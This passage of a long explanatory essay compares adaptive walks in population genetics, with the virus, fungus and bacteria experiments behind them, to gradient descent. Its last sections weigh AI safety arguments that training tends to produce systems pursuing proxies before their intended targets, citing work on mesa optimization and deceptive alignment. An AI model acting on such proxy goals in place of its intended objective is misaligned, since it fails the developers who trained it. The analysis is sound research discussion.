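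The halfway result depends on both the gaps and the formula for the odds. Orr shows that if all the gaps were equal, the mean rank would be (i + 1)/3, which is about 3.7 for i = 10. He also checked the halfway result by simulation, drawing the fitnesses of 3,000 neighbours from three distributions. Even for a current type of rank 150, where the theory gives a mean of 38, the simulated means were between 38.05 and 39.97.

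### How much the first step gains

Walks are short because selection jumps over so many ranks at once. In Orr's simulations from rank 10, walks under natural selection took an average of 2.36 steps to reach a local peak, compared with 1.72 for greedy walks and 3.35 for random ones. Starting from rank 50 raised the natural selection average only to 3.18.

The average gain in fitness from one step is 2C(i − 1)/i, which equals C when only one better mutant exists and approaches 2C when there are many. The average gain declines with each step, but the averages stay within a factor of about two of one another. In any single walk, the first step might still gain ten times as much as the second.

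Over a whole walk, the first step accounts on average for at least 30 percent of the total gain in fitness, and the largest step for at least 50 percent. Orr found both figures by simulation, and they barely changed with the distribution of fitnesses. Both figures depend on new neighbours being drawn at random from the same distribution at every step. The result for mean rank concerns a single step, so it doesn't need this assumption. In Fisher's model, single steps contribute much less, perhaps partly because a walk there can continue forever in ever smaller steps.

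A walk's last step often gains more on average than its first, because a very large jump is likely to land on the peak and so end the walk.

Some early experiments fit the prediction of large first gains. Orr cites one in which a virus adapted to high temperature through five mutations, and the first accounted for about 75 percent of the total gain. In a related virus, though, the first three mutations together accounted for half of the gain.

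### A test with 20 virus populations

Rokyta, Joyce and colleagues were the first to test the predicted odds, in *An empirical test of the mutational landscape model of adaptation* (2005). They started 20 populations of a bacteria-infecting virus from the same genotype. They let about 10,000 virus particles in each flask multiply to about 100 million over 40 minutes, then moved a sample to a fresh flask. After 8 to 16 transfers, when fitness had clearly risen, they sequenced the genomes to identify the first beneficial mutation that had fixed. They found nine different mutations and measured the fitness of each ten times.

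With nine improvements available, the current type has rank 10, as in the table above. The theory predicts that the best mutant should have fixed first in about six of the 20 populations, but it did so in only one. The fourth-best fixed first in six populations and the second-best in five. The average rank of the first mutant to fix was 3.95, roughly midway between the 3 that the theory predicts and the 5 expected from a random walk. A statistical test gave P = 0.10, so if the theory were correct, a mismatch at least this large would occur about one time in ten. That is weak evidence against the theory, but Rokyta and colleagues judged the fit inadequate and looked for the cause.

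They found it in the mutation rates. Both of the common winners came from a change of the DNA base C to T, which they estimated to happen 8.5 times as often as the change from G to T that produced the best mutant. When mutation rates differ, they no longer cancel, and the odds become

P(j fixes next) = μⱼsⱼ / (μ₁s₁ + μ₂s₂ + … + μᵢ₋₁sᵢ₋₁).

Allowing for different mutation rates raised P to 0.49 and made the observed results 21 times as likely. So which improvement selection takes first depends on how often each one arises as well as how good it is. When mutation rates differ this much, selection will usually take a good mutation that arises often before a slightly better one that arises rarely.

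### When the best improvement does not stand out

The gaps C, C/2, C/3 imply that the advantages of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution. Rokyta, Beisel and colleagues tested this in *Beneficial Fitness Effects Are Not Exponential for Two Viruses* (2008), using the same nine mutations and 16 mutations that allowed a second virus to grow on a new host. They rejected the exponential distribution for both viruses (P = 0.006 and P < 0.001). A distribution with an upper limit fitted better, and within that limit large advantages seemed to be about as common as small ones.

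Joyce, Rokyta and colleagues (2008), in *A General Extreme Value Theory Model for the Adaptation of DNA Sequences*, worked out what this does to the odds. They describe the distribution of advantages by a number κ, which is 0 for the exponential, negative if there is an upper limit and positive if very large advantages are more common than in the exponential. The mean rank of the next type is then approximately

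1 + ((i − 2)/2) × ((1 − κ)/(2 − κ)).

Setting κ = 0 gives Orr's result. The virus data suggest a κ of about −1, for which the mean rank is (i + 1)/3, the same as with equal gaps. For i = 10, the best mutant's chance of fixing first drops from 31 percent at κ = 0 to 20 percent at κ = −1. At 20 percent, it should have fixed first in four of the 20 virus populations, which is closer to the one population in which it did.

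How reliably selection takes the best improvement first depends on how much better it is than the others. If all the improvements are equally good, selection becomes a random walk. If the best is far better than the rest, selection becomes a greedy walk, although the approximate formula fails well before that point. The halfway position between these extremes is therefore a special case.

### Walks of one to three steps in a fungus

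The virus experiment covered only first steps. In *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, Schoustra, Bataillon and colleagues (2009) followed whole walks in 118 populations of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* for 800 generations. The founding strain carried a fungicide-resistance mutation that reduced its fitness by about 46 percent when no fungicide was present, and the experiment used none. Every five days, or about 80 generations, they transferred a sample of each colony to a fresh plate. The samples contained about 50,000 cell nuclei for half of the populations and about 500 for the other half.

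The study measured fitness by colony diameter and inferred the number and size of the steps by fitting statistical models to each population's fitness over time. Crosses between evolved strains and the original strain supported the estimated numbers of mutations.

The walks had one to three steps, with a mean of 2.20. The populations with large samples took slightly more steps than those with small samples (2.39 against 2.00) and gained more fitness on average (48 against 38 percent). In the large-sample populations, the first mutation to fix raised fitness by 21 percent on average. This is about 44 percent of the final gain, which is consistent with Orr's minimum of 30 percent.

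Later steps were smaller on average, but individual steps varied so much that the fitted decline explained less than 5 percent of the variation. In the two populations examined for this, fewer improvements were available as fitness rose. Most populations stopped improving by about generation 500, at different levels of fitness, which suggests that they had reached different peaks. Only five of the 118 became sensitive to the fungicide again, so nearly all had recovered without undoing the original damage.

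### Competition between improvements

In large populations the assumption of weak mutation often fails, and several beneficial mutations spread at once. If the organisms reproduce asexually, mutations in different lineages can't combine, so the lineages compete and at most one takes over. Biologists call this competition clonal interference.

Clonal interference favours large effects because small improvements spread slowly. Schoustra and colleagues use the approximation that a mutation takes about 2 ln(Ns)/s generations to spread through a population of effective size N. For N equal to a million, that is about 230 generations if s = 0.1 and about 1,840 if s = 0.01. The weaker mutation is exposed to competitors for eight times as long, and many of them will be fitter. In Gillespie's model, a small improvement is safe once it has survived its first few generations, but with clonal interference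 it can become common and still lose. This moves selection closer to a greedy walk.

The fungus results partly show this. In the first step, the large-sample populations fixed fewer mutations of small effect, and the effects had a standard deviation of 0.085, compared with 0.16 in the small-sample populations. The average effects were almost the same, at 0.21 and 0.20. Schoustra and colleagues explain that small improvements fail in both cases, because they are outcompeted in large populations and lost by chance in small ones. Both averages were well above the 0.13 they measured for beneficial mutants of the founding strain that had not yet fixed.

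### Frequent improvements in long-term bacterial evolution

The longest-running evidence comes from an experiment in which 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved in the same sugar-limited medium for more than 75,000 generations. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) inserted a short piece of DNA, which usually disables the gene it lands in, at more than 100,000 places in the bacteria's genomes. They then grew the mutants together and used sequencing to track which became more common.

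In one population, 6.8 percent of insertions were beneficial in the ancestor, 4.3 percent after 2,000 generations and 3.2 percent after 15,000. The sizes of the benefits fitted an exponential distribution at both later times but clearly did not in the ancestor. Couce and colleagues conclude that the exponential pattern appears only after a population has adapted somewhat to its environment. This would also explain the virus results, if those viruses were poorly adapted to their test conditions. Orr's odds are therefore least reliable for the first steps of adaptation to a new environment.

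They also compared the measured benefits with the mutations that had spread in the 12 populations over 60,000 generations. How often mutations in a gene spread was only weakly correlated with their benefit in the ancestor (r = 0.26), and much more strongly with the gene's target size (r = 0.71), which is roughly the length of DNA in which a mutation can have the beneficial effect. The method may partly explain why the first correlation was weak, since insertions rarely imitate mutations that fine-tune a gene.

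Improvements that arise often have an advantage in these populations, even though intense clonal interference might be expected to make the size of the benefit matter more. When many large improvements compete, the frequent ones have more chances to get an early start or to land in a lineage that is already ahead. More than half of the early adaptive mutations appeared to disable a gene. Because there are many more ways to break a gene than to refine it, crude improvements arise first even where better ones exist.

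Beneficial mutations that did not fix early seldom stayed beneficial. Of the insertions that were beneficial in the ancestor, 5.9 percent were still beneficial after 2,000 generations, while 76.9 percent had become neutral and 17.2 percent harmful. Couce and colleagues suggest that many of them altered the same cellular process, so once one mutation had made the change, the others gave no further benefit.

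## Is gradient descent an adaptive walk?

Gradient descent is an adaptive walk only in a loose sense. Both improve a little at a time using local information, and several proofs show that selection on very small mutations follows the gradient on average. But the biological results about early steps depend on three features of mutations that have no counterpart in gradient descent: they vary in size, arise regardless of whether they help, and survive partly by chance.

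Networks can learn by a literal adaptive walk. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) trains them on handwritten digits by randomly changing one or more parameters at a time and keeping every change that does not raise the loss. Gradient descent and an adaptive walk can therefore cross the same landscape, with low loss taking the place of high fitness, but they choose each step differently.

### Why selection follows the gradient on average

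Suppose a parent's genome consists of real numbers, like a network's parameters. A mutation adds a small random vector ε to the genome, and the fitter the mutant is compared with its parent, the more likely it is to replace the parent. We can then use symmetry to derive the average step.

1. If the mutation is very small, fitness f changes by about ε·∇f, which is the slope multiplied by the distance the mutation moves uphill. Sideways movement makes no difference.
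2. Every mutation has a mirror image with the same uphill part and the opposite sideways part. If all directions are equally likely, the two arise equally often. They also survive equally often, because they have the same fitness, so their sideways parts cancel on average.
3. A mutation and its exact reverse arise equally often too, but the one that goes uphill survives more often. The average step therefore points straight up the gradient.

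The argument assumes an unchanging fitness function, a fixed number of continuous genes, and mutations that are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction. If mutations are more likely in some directions, the average step is biased towards them. The argument also assumes one parent with one successor, but this pair can represent a whole population under strong selection and weak mutation. The argument can also be extended to populations that exchange genes. Tiny mutations barely affect one another's fitness, so several can spread at once and each fixes or disappears independently.

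The length of the average step depends on how a mutation's chance of fixing varies with its fitness. If a mutation with advantage s fixes with probability 2s and harmful ones never fix, the average change per mutation is σ²∇ln f, where σ is the typical change to each gene. This is gradient ascent on ln f with a constant step size.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived the same kind of limit for neural networks. They changed every parameter by a random amount with standard deviation σ and always accepted a change that lowered the loss. They accepted a change that raised the loss by ΔL with probability e^(−βΔL), so a larger β means stricter selection. For finite β and very small σ, the parameters on average follow

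dθ/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇L,

which is ordinary gradient descent. If β is infinite, so that no change can raise the loss, the average becomes

dθ/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/|∇L|.

Dividing the gradient by its length keeps its direction but makes the search move as fast on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

Their simulations confirmed the correspondence. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 evolutionary runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. This match depends heavily on averaging, because an accepted mutation in that network is about 87σ long, and on average only about 0.8σ of that is in the downhill direction.

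Developers usually train a network once, so they care about a single run. The average over runs describes a single run well only while the runs stay close together. If half the runs climb one peak and half climb another, their average may lie in the valley between, where no run would settle.

### Noise, step size and the meaning of "equivalent"

Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of training examples. Its randomness comes from the choice of examples, whereas in the models above it comes from the mutations. *Stochastic gradient descent on the epigenetic landscape* (2026) draws the same distinction for its model of cells, in which explicit noise lets cells cross barriers between minima.

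The difference can affect which parameters move together. Suppose each training example pushes two parameters in the same direction, some pushing both up and others both down, so that the pushes cancel over the whole dataset. SGD will still move the two parameters up or down together from batch to batch, whereas random mutations would move them independently.

Critics of the equivalence have also objected that the symmetry argument does not determine the step size, while gradient descent has a definite one, the learning rate η. Some of the acceptance rules above produce a constant learning rate, which largely answers this objection.

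A more damaging criticism is that the result was almost inevitable. In these models, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so any average movement has to follow it. Nearly every method that compares nearby points would pass the same test, so we learn little about selection in particular from the result.

Defenders of the analogy reply that practical training seldom uses plain SGD, and that SGD's variants also differ from one another in noise and step size. They add that a changing environment could supply the correlated noise that the simplest model lacks. These replies are adequate for broad claims, such as that both processes can get stuck at a local optimum. They are weaker for claims about learning order, because anything that changes how fast parameters move relative to one another could change which solution comes first.

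Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, builds a changing environment into a model of an asexual population. The population forms a cloud of genomes around a mean. If the cloud is narrow compared with the curvature of the landscape, its mean moves each generation by

V∇ln F,

where V is the variance of the cloud and F is that generation's fitness function. The variance acts as the learning rate, and a new environment in each generation corresponds to a new batch of examples.

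Grimmer's total population evolves without any randomness from sampling. Noise enters when one follows a randomly chosen part of it, and for the simplest case Grimmer derives how much:

w² = μ² − (σ²next − σ²now).

Here w² is the variance of the noise, μ² is the variance that mutation adds each generation, and σ² is now the variance of the part being followed, which serves as the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate requires extra noise, and it can rise by at most μ² per generation. Grimmer counts SGD with this noise as a faithful simulation of evolution. Adam, a popular optimiser that also uses past gradients, qualifies only after changes to how it builds up momentum.

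Grimmer faults Whitelam and colleagues for taking their acceptance rule and its "temperature" from physics instead of population genetics. But Grimmer's population always contains a continuous spread of variants, whereas adaptive walk theory assumes a population of one type with rare mutants. Moving a model away from an adaptive walk can therefore bring it closer to SGD.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, fits natural selection, SGD, Adam and many other methods into one equation:

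Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f pushes towards better performance, M rescales the movement, b covers momentum and similar effects, and ξ is noise. Frank presents the equation as a way to divide change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. Because the equation fits so many methods, it cannot by itself predict which solution any of them reaches first.

### A proof that starts from Gillespie and Orr

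*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) turns the mutational landscape model into a class of algorithms that try random changes of limited size, evaluate each separately and keep the best. The paper proves that, for a single batch of examples on a smooth landscape with a nonzero gradient, the chosen change approaches the SGD update as the number of candidates grows without limit and the step size shrinks to zero.

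Keeping the best candidate makes this a greedy walk. In Gillespie's model, a better mutant is only more likely to fix first, and the proof starts without those probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't extend Orr's halfway result to gradient descent.

The limit is also far from practical. The chance that a random vector lies within 30 degrees of the gradient is about one in 3,500 with ten parameters and about one in 10³¹ with 100. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that random search can still work because SGD's updates are also scattered. In their digit-recognition network, updates from different batches of four images most often differed in direction by about 80 degrees. A search with 20 candidates per step trained a network of 9,854 parameters to over 60 percent accuracy in 800 steps.

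They apply Gillespie's odds separately to transfer learning, in which a network that already performs well learns a related task. The network resembles a population whose environment has just changed, because both start from a good point that few nearby changes improve. The odds again describe random search near the trained network, not the steps SGD would take from it.

Kucharavy and colleagues also measured how random changes affected networks trained with SGD. About half of the changes helped a network before training, when its parameters were random, and none helped once it had reached its optimum. When a trained network began learning digits that had been left out of its earlier training, the effects of the changes fitted the mutational landscape model. These results are evidence that loss landscapes and fitness landscapes have similar shapes, but they don't show that SGD crosses its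 landscape as a population would.

### The price of blindness

In Fisher's model, extra traits make a blind step less likely to help. A gradient step has a direction, so most of this penalty disappears. Take a round bowl with loss

L = (k/2)|θ|².

The gradient is kθ, so one step with learning rate 1/k moves the parameters from θ to θ − (1/k)kθ = 0, which is exactly the optimum. This holds for any number of parameters.

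A blind search on the same bowl with n parameters closes only about 0.2/n of the remaining distance per trial, even with the best possible mutation size. Halving the distance takes about 340 trials with 100 parameters and 3.4 million with a million.

Real networks are less hostile to blind search than round bowls are. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, compares one random trial with one gradient step and finds that the slowdown is roughly

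2π × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / λ₁,

where λ₁ to λₙ are the curvatures of the loss in its n principal directions, starting with the largest. In neural networks a few directions curve sharply and most are almost flat. The curvatures fall roughly as k⁻ᵃ, where k is now a direction's rank and a is between about 0.8 and 1.3. The table applies Whitelam's results to networks of three sizes.

| Parameters | Slowdown, round bowl | Slowdown, a = 0.8 | Slowdown, a = 1.3 |
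|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 490 | 51 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 49,000 | 170 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 million | 470 | 24 |

When a is above 1, the slowdown levels off as the network gains parameters. Whitelam calls this a scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes the curvatures are fixed and positive, which they may not be in real networks. If the argument is roughly right, the dimension that matters is smaller than the number of parameters, even for blind search.

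Gradient descent also has a limit on step size. On a bowl with uneven curvature, it overshoots further at every step if the learning rate exceeds 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest curvature. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) derives a similar condition for populations: genetic variance must be small enough given the curvature near a fitness peak. The paper relates this condition to overshooting in Fisher's model.

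This limit does not depend on the number of parameters, but uneven curvature still slows training. If one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, a learning rate of 0.01 removes the error along the first in a single step. The error along the second shrinks by 1 percent per step and takes 69 steps to halve.

### All improvements at once

When mutations are rare, a population acquires one improvement at a time and loses most improvements by chance before they spread. Gradient descent moves all parameters at once, so a weak improvement progresses slowly but doesn't have to survive a period when it is rare and could be lost by chance.

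Adaptive walks, averaged over many populations, divide their fitness gains among mutations in a similar way to how gradient descent divides the fall in loss among parameters. A mutation with three times the advantage of another fixes first three times as often and raises fitness three times as much when it does, so it contributes nine times as much to the average gain. In gradient descent, each parameter's contribution to the fall in loss is proportional to its slope squared, so a parameter with three times the slope also contributes nine times as much. A greedy walk would get all of its next gain from the mutation with the larger advantage.

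Gradient descent is still greedy in a different sense, because among all very short steps of the same length, the one directly opposite the gradient lowers the loss the most.

Another difference is that selection acts on the advantage of a complete mutant, whereas gradient descent responds only to the slope at the current parameters. This could reverse the order in which solutions arrive. Suppose one change would eventually lower the loss by 1 but starts with a slope of 0.01, and another would lower it by only 0.1 but starts with a slope of 1. If each were available as a single mutation, selection would favour the first by ten to one, but gradient descent would begin almost entirely with the second.

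### Two changes that need each other

In biology, two mutations that are each harmful alone can take a hundred million times as long to fix as a single beneficial one. Gradient descent often faces a much lower barrier. Suppose success depends on the product of two parameters, a and b, with loss

L = ½(s − ab)²,

where s is the strength of the signal. Each parameter is useless if the other is zero. While both are small,

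da/dt ≈ sb and db/dt ≈ sa,

so each one's growth speeds up the other's. If both start at ε, they grow as εe^(st) and become large after a time of about ln(1/ε)/s. For ε = 0.001 and s = 1, this is about 7 units of time.

Starting a thousand times closer to zero only doubles the wait, to about 14. In the biological case, making mutations ten times rarer makes the wait a hundred times longer. The barrier is low because parameters change continuously. A slight increase in *a* already makes *b* slightly useful, whereas a population has to wait for a complete second mutation.

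Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that components with few dependencies develop first. Most of what remains of that argument is that gradient descent delays components that need each other, though the delay can be short when there are only two.

The barrier rises steeply with the number of components. If success depends on the product of three parameters that all start at 0.001, the wait is about 1,000 units, and with four it is about 500,000. Starting values also matter much more with three or more parameters than with two. If the three parameters start at 0.1 instead, the wait is only about ten units.

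If the parameters start at exactly zero, the slope is zero and gradient descent never moves. It can also fail when training adds a penalty of (d/2)(a² + b²) to discourage large parameters. The two parameters then grow at the rate s − d. With s = 1, setting d = 0.5 doubles the wait, and with d above 1 both parameters shrink back to zero. Gradient descent without noise cannot cross such a valley, but a population could eventually cross it by a rare double mutation.

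One direct comparison fits the idea that gradients help with coordinated changes. *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (2026) trained the same small network on five tasks by evolutionary search and by Adam. Evolutionary search solved the problem in 76.7 percent of runs, compared with 100 percent for Adam at one learning rate and 90 percent at a lower one. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of searching over parameters that depend on one another, although it compared only one evolutionary algorithm with Adam.

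### What happens to step sizes

Orr's result that early steps are larger, on average, does not apply to gradient descent. The length of a gradient step is the learning rate multiplied by the slope, and the engineer chooses the learning rate. On a round bowl with curvature k and a learning rate of 0.1/k, each step is 90 percent as long as the one before. The step lengths form a geometric sequence, like Orr's, but they shrink because the slope flattens near the bottom. Halving the learning rate changes the ratio to 95 percent on the same landscape.

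Other choices remove the pattern. Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step equally long. Many training schedules start with a low learning rate and raise it during a warm-up, so the first steps can be among the smallest.

The equivalence proofs cannot support the result because they assume that mutation size shrinks to zero. In that limit, Fisher's formula gives every mutation a nearly even chance of helping, however many traits there are. This removes the contrast between large and small mutations that Kimura's and Orr's results depend on. Biologists also use a similar limit. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics, in which a population of a single type moves continuously through a fitness landscape instead of jumping.

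Like the steps of an adaptive walk, each step of gradient descent depends only on local information. Gradient descent resembles a greedy walk more than a random one, but the theory's distribution of step sizes is specific to biology. Learning a whole ability may be a closer counterpart to a mutation than a single gradient step is. In the example with two parameters, the product stays below 10 percent of its final value until time 5.8 and passes 90 percent at time 8.0. On a graph of a long training run, this rise would look like a single jump.

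Whether the early jumps in training are the largest would depend on slopes, starting values and how many components each ability needs, not on fixation probabilities.

### Does the evolution analogy predict anything new?

AI safety researchers have argued over whether comparing training with evolution predicts anything that knowledge of deep learning does not. Defenders of the analogy point to many parallels. Species adapted to one niche often do badly outside it, just as networks that overfit their training data do badly on new data. Species lose structures they no longer use, and networks that learn a second task often forget the first. Mutation rates and learning rates both work best at intermediate values. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria where there are no antibiotics, and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs generally perform worse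 overall.

Sceptics answer that anyone who knows a little about deep learning already knows these things, and that an analogy's fit with known facts is weak evidence that it can predict unknown ones. They think the brain is a better guide because it has inspired successful designs such as convolutional networks, which process images in a way loosely based on the visual system.

They also point out two differences between gradient descent and evolution. Learning rates usually fall during training, which has no obvious parallel in evolution. A network also computes its output in a fairly small number of successive steps, so training can only find solutions that need no more steps than that. A mutation can alter a process of development that takes millions of successive steps, provided the organism has enough energy. Gradient descent may therefore be unable to make a change that is simple for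 evolution.

Defenders of the analogy reply that complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per base, so a clever biologist might have predicted falling learning rates. They also doubt that the analogy should be judged by whether it inspires new designs, since evolution may be a better guide to general tendencies than to architectures. But at least some accept that detailed evidence about deep learning, where available, should override the analogy.

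The sceptics have the better case on learning order, because researchers can save copies of a network throughout training and test each one instead of inferring the order from biology. They can still use the analogy to decide what to measure, such as whether abilities that need several components appear later than those that need only one.

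## Does the theory predict that proxies come before targets?

Adaptive walk theory predicts which improvements a population is likely to take first, but it doesn't distinguish improvements that serve a proxy from those that serve the target. A prediction that proxies come first therefore needs extra premises about how hard each kind of solution is to reach. No published work seems to make this argument from adaptive walk theory by name, so the version here combines claims from population genetics, AI safety and research on neural networks:

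1. Early changes tend to be the ones that bring large immediate gains.
2. A crude proxy brings a large immediate gain and takes few changes.
3. Pursuing the target takes more changes. The system needs a concept of the target (an internal signal that tracks it) and a link from that concept to its actions, and neither is much use without the other.
4. Training should therefore reach a proxy-seeking solution before a target-seeking one.

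Hubinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019, but their argument applied only to systems that pursue the target by way of the proxy. The argument here could also apply to the mouse that ran to the corner of the maze, since it requires only that going to the corner is easier to learn than going to the cheese.

### Do large immediate gains come first?

In biology, proxies usually come before targets, but the order is probabilistic. In *Adaptive walks and extreme value theory* (2011), as in Gillespie's model, the probability of each step depends on the mutation's chance of fixing.

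The number of proxies also affects the odds that one comes before the target. Suppose one mutation makes an organism pursue the target and gives it a 10 percent advantage, while ten others each make it pursue a different proxy and give it a 3 percent advantage. If all eleven arise equally often, the chance that the target mutation fixes first is 0.10/(0.10 + 10 × 0.03), or 25 percent, so a proxy will probably come first even though the target mutation gives the largest advantage.

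Gradient descent would start on all eleven changes at once, so no proxy could come first by chance. If the slopes were proportional to the advantages, the target would account for about 53 percent of the initial fall in loss, because each change contributes in proportion to the square of its slope. For trained networks, the premise therefore has to be about steep slopes rather than large total gains.

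In some versions of the biological theory, distant solutions are also easier to reach. *Stochastic individual-bases models* describes adaptive walks in which the odds of a step balance the gain in fitness against the number of mutations required, so the population can sometimes jump over a fitness valley. *Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* similarly argues that natural selection needs each change to be useful on its own, but that gradient descent changes many things at once and so could build algorithms that become useful only after several steps.

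That is only partly right, because gradient descent moves a parameter only if the loss has some slope in that parameter's direction.

### Why training might build on proxies

Some AI safety researchers argue that networks are very likely to learn proxies because gradient descent is greedy. They divide what a network learns into a world model, which represents things in the environment, and heuristics, which are simple rules for acting on those representations. A rule like "go towards cheese" can't form until the network represents cheese in some way. Targets are often abstract, and a network can represent them only after it has learned many simpler things.

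Gradient descent takes the steepest route, on which every update has to improve performance immediately. This differs from the shortest route to the target, which would be to complete the relevant part of the world model first and then attach rules for action to it. Until the network represents the target, the available improvements come from attaching rules to simpler things that correlate with the target. By the time the network represents the target, those rules may already work so well that using the new representation would improve performance only a little.

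This argument assumes that a better world model doesn't help the network until it has rules for acting on it. That is plausible for an agent that learns from scratch through rewards alone, but it is not true of a language model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. A better representation of the world directly improves those predictions, so gradient descent can build one even if the network has no rules for pursuing goals.

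*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, makes almost the opposite guess about early training. It argues that, on hard problems, something that correlates with the target is easy to find and most of the early improvement comes from understanding the world. The talk still assumes that systems begin with "proxies and heuristics", but doesn't derive this.

*Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* argues that a fairly complicated training objective probably has simpler proxies that correlate highly with it, and that gradient descent is likely to find one of these relatively early. Further refinement then brings diminishing returns. The talk makes an exception for simple objectives such as predicting text, which a system might learn directly.

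A proxy doesn't have to be simple. The number of words in a student's essay is a simple proxy for its quality, but a particular examiner's opinion is also a proxy and may be harder to learn than the quality itself. The premise is plausible because there are many possible proxies. If hundreds of things correlate with a complicated target, at least one of them is probably easier to learn than the target, and one is enough for training to reach a proxy first.

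In the maze, it is less obvious that the proxy was easier. The network had to learn to find its way through the walls whether it was heading for the corner or the cheese, and recognising a piece of cheese is not a very abstract task. To explain the result by saying that corners are easier, one would need separate evidence, such as a measurement of how quickly the same network learns to reach each destination when the location of the other is no guide to the reward.

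### A worked example with two features

A small model shows how ease of learning and accuracy combine. A network must predict a label that is +1 or −1, each half the time, from two features that are also +1 or −1. The target feature always matches the label, and the proxy feature matches it 90 percent of the time. Researchers use "predictivity" for a feature's accuracy and "availability" for how easily a network can extract it.

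The model represents availability by multiplying each feature by a fixed scale before it enters the network. The scale is 0.3 for the target and 1 for the proxy, which makes the proxy easier to use, although it is less accurate. The network outputs a weighted sum of the scaled features. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent with very small steps minimizes a loss equal to half the mean squared error.

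Let T be the target's scale multiplied by its weight, and P the same for the proxy. These are the amounts that the two features supply to the output. Let *a* and *b* be the two scales, and let *c* be the correlation between proxy and label, which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Then

dT/dt = a²(1 − T − cP)

dP/dt = b²(c − cT − P).

The terms in brackets measure how strongly each feature correlates with the remaining error. The scale is squared because a larger scale makes the weight grow faster and also multiplies that weight in the output. At the start, T grows at a rate of 0.3² = 0.09 and P at a rate of 0.8, so the proxy grows almost nine times as fast.

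| Time | Supplied by proxy (P) | Supplied by target (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

If the sign of the output is the network's answer, the network follows the proxy whenever the two features disagree and P is larger than T. So it is proxy-seeking until about time 18 and target-seeking afterwards. By time 4 the loss has already fallen from 0.5 to about 0.125, and someone watching only the loss might think the network had learned most of the task.

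The proxy also slows the target's growth. At time 4, the target's share is growing at less than a third of its initial rate because the proxy has already removed much of the error that would have driven that growth. This effect is called gradient starvation.

In this model, the feature with the larger product of squared scale and correlation with the label leads at the start, whether it is the proxy or the target. The proxy therefore leads if b²c is greater than a². With a proxy scale of 1 and an accuracy of 90 percent, the target's scale must be below about 0.89 for this to happen. If both scales are 1, the target leads from the start and the network is never proxy-seeking.

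How long the proxy phase lasts depends mostly on how often the proxy fails in training. With the scales at 0.3 and 1, the target overtakes the proxy at these times:

| How often the proxy matches the label | Time at which the target takes over |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 2 |
| 90% | about 18 |
| 99% | about 180 |
| 99.9% | about 1,840 |
| 100% | never |

Once the proxy is fairly accurate, the phase lasts about ten times longer if the proxy fails a tenth as often. If the proxy never fails, the two features always carry the same information, so training ends as soon as their contributions add up to 1. The proxy then permanently accounts for about 92 percent of the output, because the network has no training error left to move it towards the target.

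Both features are present in the input from the start, so this model tests the effect of steep slopes but not the claim that a target needs a concept and a link. It also has only two weights and, if the proxy sometimes fails, only one solution. In a larger network, the target might never take over from the proxy, or the network might memorise the cases where the proxy fails.

### Human motives as evolved proxies

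Human evolution is the usual example of the need for a concept and a link. Natural selection favoured people who left more offspring, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes people as acting on motives such as pleasure, love and curiosity. In the environment where humans evolved, those motives correlated with having more offspring. They no longer do so reliably, because people use contraception. Similarly, a taste for sweet food once helped people find scarce nutrition but now makes many of them overweight.

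One explanation is that evolution could not reach the target. A mutation could make people care about genetic fitness as such only if their brains already had some representation of it, and nobody had that concept until modern times. Hunger, sexual desire and affection for children required only signals that brains could already detect, so a mutation could strengthen these motives directly.

The explanation is harder to accept for a simpler target, the number of surviving grandchildren. Our ancestors could certainly think about that, and it is a much better guide to genetic fitness than hunger or curiosity is. If having the concept were enough, we might expect selection to have made the wish for grandchildren a dominant motive. Most people would like some grandchildren, but few organise their lives around having as many as possible.

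Defenders of the explanation answer that a concept is only one requirement. People would also have to use it in planning at least occasionally, carry out those plans, and have more descendants as a result. Some genetic change would then have to be able to strengthen the habit. Planning for grandchildren could have failed at any of these points. It is hard to work out how a friendship today affects the number of one's grandchildren, and a person who simply enjoyed friendship might have had just as many.

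The answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the link between the concept and a motive, rather than on the concept itself. Modern behaviour also suggests that understanding a target doesn't by itself create a motive to pursue it. Many people now understand genetic fitness well and could have far more offspring than they do, for instance by donating sperm, but hardly anyone does this for the sake of fitness.

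Researchers also disagree about whether humans were ever under selection for a single target. Selection favours whatever traits help at the time, and these change with the environment. Some argue that people still pursue roughly what selection favoured in their ancestors, including a number of children that varies with circumstances, so contraception is a less sharp break than is usually claimed. A training process, by contrast, can apply one criterion throughout, which might produce a more consistent motive. Others reply that abstract motives such as curiosity can still lead to very different actions once the world changes, whether or not selection had a single target.

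The human case fits the argument that proxies come before targets, but it is weak evidence about systems in which the concept of the target is available early. Animals felt hunger hundreds of millions of years before any animal could represent genetic fitness, so the proxies almost had to come first.

### When the concept of the target is already there

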